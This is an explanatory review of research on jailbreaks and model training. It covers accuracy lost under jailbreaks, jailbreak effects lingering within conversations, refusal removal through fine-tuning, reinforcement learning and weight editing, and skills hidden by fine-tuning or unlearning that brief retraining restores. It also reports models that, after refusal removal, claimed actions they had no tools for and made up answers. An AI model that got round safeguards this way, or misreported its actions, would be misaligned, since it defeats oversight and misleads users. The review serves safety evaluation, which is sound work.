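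Jailbroken models lose some of their accuracy because they can't read the disguised question. In the transcripts of three models on GPQA Diamond, decoding the text successfully correlated strongly with answering correctly (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. This would explain why Haiku lost about a third of its accuracy even on WMDP Bio, where reasoning hardly helps, since it often failed to decode the question and so couldn't use what it knew.

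Models that can read the question still tend to lose more performance on tasks that require reasoning. Averaged over all models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they tested only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend when they moved from grade-school to competition mathematics.

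The loss may be larger when a model works as an agent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, compared with 8 to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-and-answer tests. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. But the researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to a long task, and in one case they say the adaptation replaced the task's own instructions. The agent also only partly followed the codes it was supposed to use. The 40% loss may therefore reflect these adaptations as much as agents in general.

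The two studies differ on whether the jailbreak tax is smaller for more capable models. Nikolić and colleagues found similar taxes across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their largest losses came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request. They told that model not to change the question itself, but rewriting can still obscure or distort information that even a very capable target model cannot recover. The Anthropic study used fixed templates and codes, which a capable enough model can undo. This could explain the different results, but nobody seems to have tested both kinds of attack on the same range of models. The Anthropic study also covers only one company's models.

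### Why a low score under a jailbreak proves little

Llama 3.1 70B solves 94% of the mathematics problems when asked normally, but only about 8% under the rewriting attack. The weights are the same in both cases, so the low score measures how much of the skill the model could still use under that particular attack. An evaluator who had tested the model only this way might have concluded that it could barely do arithmetic.

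Each jailbreak is one attempt to find out what the model can do. If $A_j$ is the accuracy under jailbreak $j$ and $C$ the model's capability, then, apart from luck,

$$C \ge \max_j A_j.$$

A single good result raises this lower bound, but bad results don't change it. The wording of the question also matters. Across 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak, no single way of asking was best more than 20.2% of the time.

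An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor estimate of how much capability a determined attacker would lose, because an attacker needs only one method that works and will prefer the one that does the least damage. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 2% of its accuracy under an automated attack, which they consider the strongest against Anthropic's deployed filters. Most of the other jailbreaks in their set no longer get past those filters, so much of the average describes attacks that would fail anyway. They conclude that a developer should not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse when arguing that the model is safe to release.

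Both studies used harmless questions and assumed that the results carry over to harmful ones. Developers can check this more directly because they can test a version of the model without refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give outside researchers access to such versions.

### After the jailbreak prompt is gone

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so on a model running on someone's own computer, it has no effect on a new conversation, whether it reduced accuracy by 2% or 92%. In a commercial product, the jailbreak can still have later effects if saved memory or a summary carries its text forward, or if the provider restricts the user's account.

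A jailbreak may still affect later turns of the same conversation, because the jailbreak and the model's reply remain in the context. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed jailbreak attempts with a second harmful question, using 14 openly available models and Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, the models answered 20 to 29% of second questions that were unrelated to the first, depending on the attack, and 53 to 65% of follow-ups to a first question they had already answered. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because some of the unrelated questions came after failed jailbreaks. The researchers also asked the same questions at the start of a conversation, but with the attack applied, so we cannot tell how many the models would have answered without any jailbreak. They rated the harmfulness of successful answers to follow-up questions at about 4 out of 5 on average,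 but did not check whether the answers were correct.

The closest controlled test of what a reset removes does not involve a jailbreak. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns. The user then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways, and the model answered the question again. The measure was

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

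where $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer $w$, after the attempted repair or in a clean conversation. The study covered seven small open models and two benchmarks of 500 questions each, which makes 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

| Attempted repair | Pairs that returned to clean behaviour |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, a firmer system instruction, or the model checks its own answer | 2 or 3 of 14 |
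| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| Nothing of the pressure remains | 14 of 14 |

The result in the last row is almost guaranteed, since the model then reads nearly the same text as in the clean condition. The first row is more informative. After the user told Mistral 7B to ignore the earlier pressure, the wrong answer on the harder benchmark was still 66 percentage points more probable than in a clean conversation. Adding trusted evidence while leaving the history in place raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, but Shnaidman drew that evidence from the benchmark itself, and ordinary users do not have an answer key.

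If jailbreaks behave similarly, telling a model to drop a role or forget an instruction will often leave some of the effect in place, while starting a new conversation will remove it. This is only an analogy, because a false claim about a fact differs from an instruction to stop refusing. A refused request can also affect later turns. In *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026), ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests made later in 30 hand-run sessions that began with a refused request, compared with none of 40 in ten fresh sessions.

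No published study appears to measure a model's accuracy after a successful jailbreak prompt has ended. Such a study would give the model the same harmless test four times: before the jailbreak, while it is active, later in the same conversation after the subject has changed, and in a new conversation. For a model on the researcher's own computer, the last result is predictable, but the third is not, and without it nobody can say whether the jailbreak tax continues once the user returns to ordinary questions.

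### Jailbreaks in the weights

People who can download a model's weights can also change them to remove its refusals. Starting a new conversation does not undo this, but reloading the original weights does.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of jailbreaking two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate harmful replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and receives a reward for complying. The third method edits the weights directly, without training, to weaken an internal signal associated with refusal. All three brought the models close to the maximum on a scale of harmful compliance, but they had very different effects on ordinary skills. The table shows percentage scores on grade-school mathematics, programming and following precise instructions.

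| Version | Qwen: maths | Qwen: code | Qwen: instructions | Llama: maths | Llama: code | Llama: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| Refusal signal weakened | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

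Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's scores in mathematics and programming to nearly zero. Both tests require the model to write a usable solution, so part of the drop could come from a change in how it formats its answers. But its score on easy multiple-choice science questions also fell, from 73.9% to 42.4%, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Finding out whether the skills are suppressed or erased would require retraining the model, so these scores can't settle it.

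The other two methods left these six scores within about two points of the original, although reinforcement learning lowered Llama's accuracy on some other tests, including a truthfulness test where it fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. How much a jailbreak damages the answers is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last, since a lasting jailbreak can leave most skills intact and one that ends with the conversation can ruin nearly every answer.

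Fine-tuning does not always cause such damage. In the jailbreak-tax study, fine-tuning on correct answers to the refused subject removed the refusals with little loss of skill. But the training data resembled the test, so it may also have refreshed the skill. Kabir and Tiganj warn that their comparison is not fully matched. Their fine-tuned models complied less often if training stopped early, and lost more skill if it continued. They also tested only small models and did not repeat the training runs, so the ranking of the three methods could change with other settings.

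The researchers also asked each altered model to judge harmful requests instead of carrying them out. The models altered by reinforcement learning complied when asked directly, but they still judged that the requests broke the rules and that a safe assistant should refuse, about as firmly as the originals did. These judgements collapsed after supervised fine-tuning. Weakening the refusal signal left them almost intact in Llama and partly impaired them in Qwen.

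A second test added a prompt to reflect on safety before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, this lowered the harmfulness score of the Qwen version trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, but that of the version trained with supervised fine-tuning only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj take this as evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a recognition of harm that supervised fine-tuning destroys. Their Llama results support this less clearly, because the prompt had nearly the same effect after both kinds of training, lowering the score from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning.

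Removing refusals can also make a model appear more capable than it is. After reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed actions for which they had no tools, and they invented details about things that do not exist. On a test with questions about nonexistent things, Llama made up answers 16% of the time before the reinforcement learning and 97% afterwards. A short round of further training that rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do cut this to 2% but preserved most of its willingness to answer harmful requests. An evaluator who counted every non-refusal as a success would have counted many of the made-up answers as evidence of capability.

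## How fine-tuning hides a skill before it erases it

Supervised fine-tuning ruined Llama's mathematics in Kabir and Tiganj's study, but the skill may only have been suppressed. A good deal depends on how long such training goes on, because fine-tuning can stop a model from using a skill within a few hundred steps and leave the internal machinery for it intact for much longer. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.)

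*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages in small models. Most of the experiments use an artificial language, because its inventors know all its rules and can test a model on each one separately.

### A language that loses half its rules

Each sentence in this language starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those with another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model reads. The main experiment uses 24 different symbols. At every level, any of six pairs can replace a given symbol, and these pairs are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the top of the tree.

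Each sentence involves 15 choices of rule, so the language has $24\times 6^{15}$ sentences, or about 11 trillion. The 12.6-million-parameter model saw roughly 128 million of them in pre-training, so it had to learn the rules and could not just memorise sentences.

Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sentences made only from the remaining rules. The new data introduced nothing new and did not explicitly penalize the deleted rules. The researchers ran three kinds of test on checkpoints saved during up to ten million steps of this training.

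In the generation test, the model wrote 8,192 sentences. The researchers parsed them with the original grammar and counted how often deleted rules appeared at each level of the tree.

The representation test looked at the model's activations. The researchers took a sentence that used only kept rules and replaced one of them with a deleted synonym, which changes some tokens but not the symbol they stand for. They then compared the activations at the second-to-last token, from which the model predicts the last one:

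$$q=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\right].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the sentence and $\hat h$ is the list of $d$ activations, rescaled so that an unchanged list gives a $q$ of 1. A value near 1 means the model still treats the deleted rule as a synonym. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol, which shows how low $q$ would go if the model no longer recognised the synonym.

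The last test measured how well the model predicted the final token of three families of sentences.

| Test family | Rules in the sentence | Prediction error early in fine-tuning | Prediction error much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept rules only | Falls | Close to the lowest possible |
| Deleted | Deleted rules only | Rises quickly | Still rising |
| Deleted in context | Kept rules on the path from the top symbol to the last token, deleted rules everywhere else | Falls, then stays close to the lowest possible | Rises |

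The third family separates reading deleted rules from writing them. To predict the last token, the model has to interpret these rules in the preceding text, but it never has to produce one.

### What the model could still read

At the start of fine-tuning, about half of the rules the model used in its own sentences were ones the researchers had deleted from the grammar. That share fell to near zero at every level, first at the bottom of the tree and last at the top. Meanwhile, $q$ stayed close to 1, and the model kept predicting well from contexts full of deleted rules. $q$ began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time as errors on the third family began to rise.

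Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back. When the researchers supplied the first half of a sentence from the original language, in which about half the rules were deleted ones, the model read it correctly but nearly always continued with kept rules. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the deleted rules were gone. Retraining on the full language revealed more. If it began before the second stage, it restored the rules above the bottom level much faster than training from scratch did. By the end of the longest fine-tuning, every level except the top took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, so the rules at those levels can fairly be called erased.

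Very late in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common again at the top level because the model was losing the ability to tell what the first half of a sentence stood for. It wrote second halves that did not fit, and some happened to match a deleted rule, so the increase was not a recovery.

### Why the learning rate affects the two stages differently

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each step moves the weights. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten and found that

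$$t_{\text{suppression}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{erasure}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}.$$

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to erasure. If suppression took 1,000 steps and erasure 100,000, training at half the rate would take 2,000 steps to suppress the skill and 400,000 to erase it. The skill would stay hidden but intact for longer, both in absolute terms and relative to the time suppression took.

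They propose that a steady push causes suppression and random noise causes erasure. Adam, the optimisation method they used, scales each update so that a weight moves by roughly $\eta$ regardless of the gradient's size. If every batch pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction varies at random from batch to batch, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a distance $D$ therefore takes about $D/\eta$ steps in the first case and $(D/\eta)^2$ in the second. The fine-tuning data never contain a deleted rule, so training consistently pushes the model against using one. Training has no consistent effect on the model's ability to read a deleted rule, so that ability decays more slowly, through random movement of the weights.

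A second experiment supports the noise explanation. The researchers changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of any token that was already about 3,000 times less probable than the model's first choice. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before, so continued suppression evidently did not destroy them.

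The explanation for the order of suppression is less complete. The time to suppress level $\ell$ grows as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept rules, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the top takes about five times as long as the bottom. A symbol high in the tree correlates only weakly with any single token, so its training signal is weak too. But the calculation assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, and when the researchers simulated such a model, only the bottom level changed on the right schedule. They leave the timing of the higher levels unexplained.

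The researchers could also change the second stage without affecting the first. They tried two additions to each training step:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda\,(\theta_0-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\theta_0$ for the weights before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ for the strength of the addition. The first, called weight decay, is common in ordinary training and shrinks all weights towards zero. That also takes them away from their original values, and it made the representations disappear sooner. The second pulls the weights back to where they started. It delayed the loss of the representations and, when strong enough, prevented it for the whole run.

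The model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly in every case. So a very small change to the weights is enough to hide a skill, and a fine-tuned model whose weights have barely changed is a good candidate for hidden skills. Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can measure how far the weights moved, but the study gives no threshold that would apply to other models.

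### The same pattern in English and French

Luo and colleagues then pre-trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, and fine-tuned it on English alone. The share of French in its output dropped sharply well before step 100.

To test whether the model could still read French, the researchers compared its activations after a real sentence with those after the same words shuffled. The activations should differ if the model can read the language. For French, they became similar only after about step 100. Until then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict an English sentence as much as a relevant English one did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage hardly helped at all. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed English instead, and when they used English and Turkish.

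"Much later" can still be early in practice. One hundred steps of this training use 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the model's pre-training data. A developer could easily fine-tune a model of this size past both stages without noticing that they were separate.

The evidence for larger models is thin. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on code stripped of certain formatting habits, such as indenting with tabs. They saw a similar separation only "in limited cases". The work is a preprint, and its learning-rate laws are based only on the artificial grammar. These experiments do not establish its conclusion that the separation occurs generally in fine-tuning on natural language.

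### Drops that heal during training

Some skills instead drop sharply when new training begins, then return as it continues. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this the *stability gap* in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. They studied image classifiers that learn one group of classes after another. Researchers had usually tested such models only after each group was finished, but De Lange and colleagues tested them after every training step.

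On a benchmark with 20 groups of images, final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all groups, but the earlier groups had averaged 0.5% at their lowest points during training. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step gave an average low of 3.6%, so infrequent tests missed part of the drop. The gap was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike, and accuracy recovered only partially.

Language models can show the same dip during continued pre-training on new material. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes an extreme case in models learning a new language and notes that performance sometimes never recovers.

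In the main experiments of De Lange and colleagues, the classifiers kept seeing some of the old images, which could account for the recovery. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, removed that possibility. They pre-trained a language model on facts about fictitious people, such as where each person came from. The people were in two groups, A and B, whose answers came from different lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly returned, although group A never reappeared in training, and finally began a slow decline. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

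The researchers explain the collapse by splitting the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to an old question $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t).$$

The first part, $c(t)$, is the same for all old facts of one type, and the second is specific to each fact. Early in fine-tuning, the model improves fastest by favoring B's list for everybody, which makes $c(t)$ large. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

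The common shift reverses because normalisation layers keep the overall size of the activations fixed, so a large shift leaves less room for information about individual people. This does no harm while the model's predictions about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift obscures them, so further training undoes it. The old facts become readable again as a side effect.

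Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in a pre-trained model, OLMo 2 1B. Old knowledge came back when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. It kept declining when the new facts followed a pattern, as when the kind of product makes its manufacturer easier to guess, because the common shift stayed useful. Even then, removing a single direction from each matrix of weight changes restored most of the old facts, so a steady decline doesn't prove that knowledge has been erased. They studied only one pre-trained model, and they expect the recovery to be weaker with realistic data than in their simplest simulation.

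Luo and colleagues saw no such rebound in their main experiment, probably because each deleted rule competed directly with the kept ones. In the experiments on facts, the fine-tuning data didn't cover the old people, so training didn't penalize the model for recalling them. An evaluator who tests only one checkpoint can't tell whether a low score comes from a temporary collapse, lasting suppression or the start of erasure, and a good score may come from a checkpoint taken after a rebound.

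### Knowledge the model no longer applies

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed how misleading such a low score can be. They pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

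To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from step 150 and to 96% from the end of the new training. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer the old questions.

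Zheng and colleagues use the term *task alignment* for the lost ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. The simplest example is losing the right answer format, as when stray quotation marks ruined GPT-4's coding score in 2023. But format alone can't explain Zheng and colleagues' result, because the old and new questions had the same form. Palit and colleagues suggest that a common shift towards the new answers may be one concrete form of lost task alignment.

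The form of the test also affects how much forgetting an evaluator sees. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models trained further on unrelated facts quickly lost the ability to produce older ones, but their ability to verify those older facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The same forgetting could therefore look like a collapse on a free-answer test and a modest decline on a true-or-false test.

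### Preventing the loss by replaying old data

The most common protection against forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old training data into the new. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the old questions was 11% after plain fine-tuning, 77% when 20% of the old data was replayed, and 81% when half was replayed. Freezing the layers nearest the input requires no old data, but accuracy reached 44% at best. *Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that mixing in 5 to 15% of earlier data consistently preserves general abilities when developers continue pre-training. The best share varies with the model and the task.

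Developers who adapt somebody else's model often can't get its original training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that text generated by the model itself can replace it. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct nothing but the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pre-training data, including scientific titles, stories and code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, while minimising

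$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the Verilog data and $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the generated text have moved from those of the original model. This almost eliminated the loss on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The same penalty worked equally well on text from another developer's pre-training data. But when the researchers trained the model simply to imitate that text, it forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because the substitute text was new material to learn. Training on a generic mixture of web text does not guarantee that the model's old predictions stay fixed, which is the goal.

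Replay also let Marek and colleagues train at a high learning rate and still avoid most of the forgetting. Without it, they could reduce forgetting by lowering the rate, but at low rates the number of steps needed to learn the new material grew in inverse proportion to the rate, as in Luo and colleagues' first law. Replay may also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general pre-training data made training on the target material up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. Some developers already rely on replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a mixture of original training data and text generated by the unmodified base model.

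Replaying a small amount of old data during later training may preserve a skill inside a model without preserving the model's answers. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and replayed some images from earlier tasks. With only a few stored images, a simple new classifier could still separate the old classes using the network's activations, but the network's own output layer often got them wrong. This gap disappeared only when the researchers replayed nearly all the old data. If language models behave similarly, a poor score after light replay is weak evidence that a skill is gone.

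Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pre-trained two English models and then taught them Spanish, both with the replay penalty. The one that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had only six million parameters and had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter, so every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Developers train some small commercial-style models on even more data, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so it is unclear how close much larger models are to the same limit.

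## Testing whether a lost skill can be quickly restored

Zheng and colleagues' model appeared to have forgotten about 90% of its facts, but it recalled nearly all of them after brief retraining. In a recovery test based on this kind of experiment, the evaluator measures how much a model has lost, retrains it briefly, and compares it with a control model that kept the skill and went through the same retraining.

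Let $a_0$ be the damaged model's score before retraining, $a_k$ its score after $k$ updates of the weights, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the control's score. The *recovered share* is the fraction of the gap to the control that has closed:

$$R_k=\frac{a_k-a_0}{a_{\text{ref}}-a_0}.$$

If the damaged model starts at 40%, the control scores 90%, and five updates raise the damaged model to 80%, it has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, a share of 0.8. Giving the control the same updates shows whether the extra training also improves an undamaged model. If the control rises to 95%, that score is the fairer reference, and the share falls to 0.73. The test works best on large losses, because when the gap is only a few points, noise can change the share drastically.

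The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar idea on himself in the 1880s. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. His measure, called *savings*, is

$$\frac{T_{\text{first}}-T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}},$$

where $T$ is the time each round of learning took. A list that took 20 minutes at first and 12 minutes later gives savings of 40%, which shows that some memory of it had survived even though he couldn't recite it. Ebbinghaus knew his original learning time. For a language model, nobody usually knows how much training a particular skill took, so the recovered share fixes the amount of retraining and compares scores.

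### Reasoning that fails at the next round of training

Some developers teach a model to reason by training it repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether reasoning trained this way survives later training on something else. He started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an openly available model that already solved 94.7% of the test problems, and trained three versions of it on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems, with 140 updates each. The first version trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as the first, just as often, but with a different correct solution almost every time.

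Sheikh then trained each version further on everyday instructions, in a single pass over 8,544 examples. He also ran two harsher stages of 20 updates each at three times the learning rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on puzzles whose target answers contained no reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on 221 competition problems.

| Solutions in training | After reasoning training | After one pass of instructions | After harsh instructions | After harsh answer-only training |
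|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems, fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The version with fresh solutions was trained on as few problems as the version with repeated ones and was unharmed, so the damage comes from seeing the same texts again. The size of the damage is much less certain. Across four sets of repeated solutions, the model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more in the harsh instruction stage than the version that saw each solution once. Replay also prevented most of the damage in a gentler stage of 60 updates, where drawing 6.25% of each batch from the model's original solutions reduced the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

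### What brought the mathematics back

After the harsh instruction stage, none of the models started to reason on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. This would have hidden most of the difference between them, so Sheikh opened the reasoning section of every answer for the model. All the scores in the table come from this setup. The versions trained on repeated solutions still tended to stop after a few lines or loop.

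Sheikh next added the word "Wait" whenever an answer ended early or had no final result, and let the model continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the harsh instructions, but only 6.5% after the answer-only stage. So much remaining damage meant that the model had lost competence, by a criterion Sheikh had registered in advance, but retraining overturned this conclusion.

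For the retraining, he used 32 of the base model's correct solutions to new problems in each update. The next table includes two more models, which had learned from repeated solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The last row is the control.

| Repeated solutions from | Damaged by | Before | After 1 update | After 5 | After 20 | Share recovered after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
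| The model itself | Harsh instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 0.98 |
| The model itself | Answer-only training | 22.5 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 0.97 |
| The stronger model | Harsh instructions | 33.7 | 76.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.98 |
| The stronger model | Answer-only training | 1.1 | 21.6 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 0.96 |
| None (each solution seen once) | Harsh instructions, little effect | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 | |

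One update closed 72% of the gap for the first model, and five closed nearly all of it. The control barely moved.

The added "Wait" probably did less because it changes only the context. The model has to continue from its own abandoned attempt, and the weights that made it stop or loop still determine every following token. After the answer-only stage, the nudged answers became very long, and nearly half hit the length limit, but few were correct. Accuracy after that stage rose from 22.5% to 37.6% when Sheikh nudged only the answers that had no final result, compared with 26.1% under his main rule. A different prompt might have recovered more.

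Sheikh also retrained two of the damaged models on examples with almost no mathematics. To make the examples, he had the base model reason through ordinary chat requests, of which about 1 to 1.5% were worked mathematical word problems. The examples show how to open a reasoning section, work through a question and then answer. Twenty training updates on these examples recovered 98% of the loss from the harsh instructions and 97% of the loss from the answer-only training. The models had apparently kept their mathematical ability but lost the habit of reasoning through to an answer.

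How far this applies to other models is uncertain, because all the training used *adapters*. An adapter leaves each original matrix of weights $W_0$ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. The reasoning training, the harmful later stage and the retraining all changed the same adapter. Deleting it would have returned the original model, with its 94.7%, at any time. Some recovery was therefore possible in principle, and the experiment shows how little training it took. In full fine-tuning, the later stage would change $W_0$ itself and might destroy things that an adapter can only cover up. Sheikh used larger adapters in one run and found about the same damage, but did not try full fine-tuning.

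The original model could also already do competition mathematics. In a separate experiment, Sheikh taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limit of 2,048 tokens, which it had previously managed only 0.2% of the time. The version trained on each worked solution once reached 66.3%, and the version trained on repeated solutions reached 37.9%. The harsh instruction stage reduced the accuracy of all three versions to almost zero. The retraining experiment covered only competition mathematics, so we don't know whether this newer skill would have come back as easily.

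### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or facts useful for making weapons, while keeping the rest. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the material. Most tests of unlearning only ask the model questions, so a model that still has the knowledge but doesn't output it can pass.

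In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on related text that did not contain the answers. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The unlearned model had named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, but after retraining it answered "Hermione Granger".

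They found the same with invented authors. A model that had unlearned all of one author's books recovered the title of one book after retraining on questions about another. In both experiments, retraining restored the missing names more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been brief, and less often if it had been longer. This would fit the two stages that Luo and colleagues measured, in which training first hides a skill and much later destroys it. In the experiment with invented authors, recovery declined after about 40 steps of retraining.

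*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore performance almost completely after two common unlearning methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same topic, which researchers had assumed would work best, lost most of its advantage when every dataset got the same number of training steps and models were tested after each step. An influential benchmark had given larger datasets more steps and tested models only at the end, although recovery often peaks earlier. For the Harry Potter material, meaningless filler such as "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about the books.

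The form of the retraining sentences mattered more than their topic. Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. Retraining it on other facts about those ten authors restored fewer names than retraining it on name questions about different authors. At one point in the unlearning, the questions about different authors restored the names within a few updates, while the facts about the original ten restored none. An evaluator who had tried only those facts at that point would have concluded that the names were gone.

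*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training on one text also changes the probability of other texts, especially those that would push the weights in a similar direction. If the retraining text has more in common with the hidden answers than with what the model now says instead, training on it can bring the answers back even though the text doesn't contain them. This theory covers unlearning methods that directly lower the probability of certain text, but not those that scramble the model's activations.

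### Does retraining reveal the skill or teach it?

In any recovery test, the retraining may have taught the skill rather than restored it. A control that still has the skill only partly rules this out. Sheikh's control was already near the top of its range and could hardly have improved, so its steady score doesn't show how much 160 worked solutions would teach a model that couldn't do the mathematics. His experiment with chat requests is better evidence, because they gave the model very little mathematics to learn.

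For factual knowledge, an evaluator can retrain a model on some of the lost facts and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did with the old questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) developed this into a general method. The method requires facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn such facts, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. If an answer in the second group returns, the model must have kept it through the unlearning, unless it made a lucky guess.

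They calculated a recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

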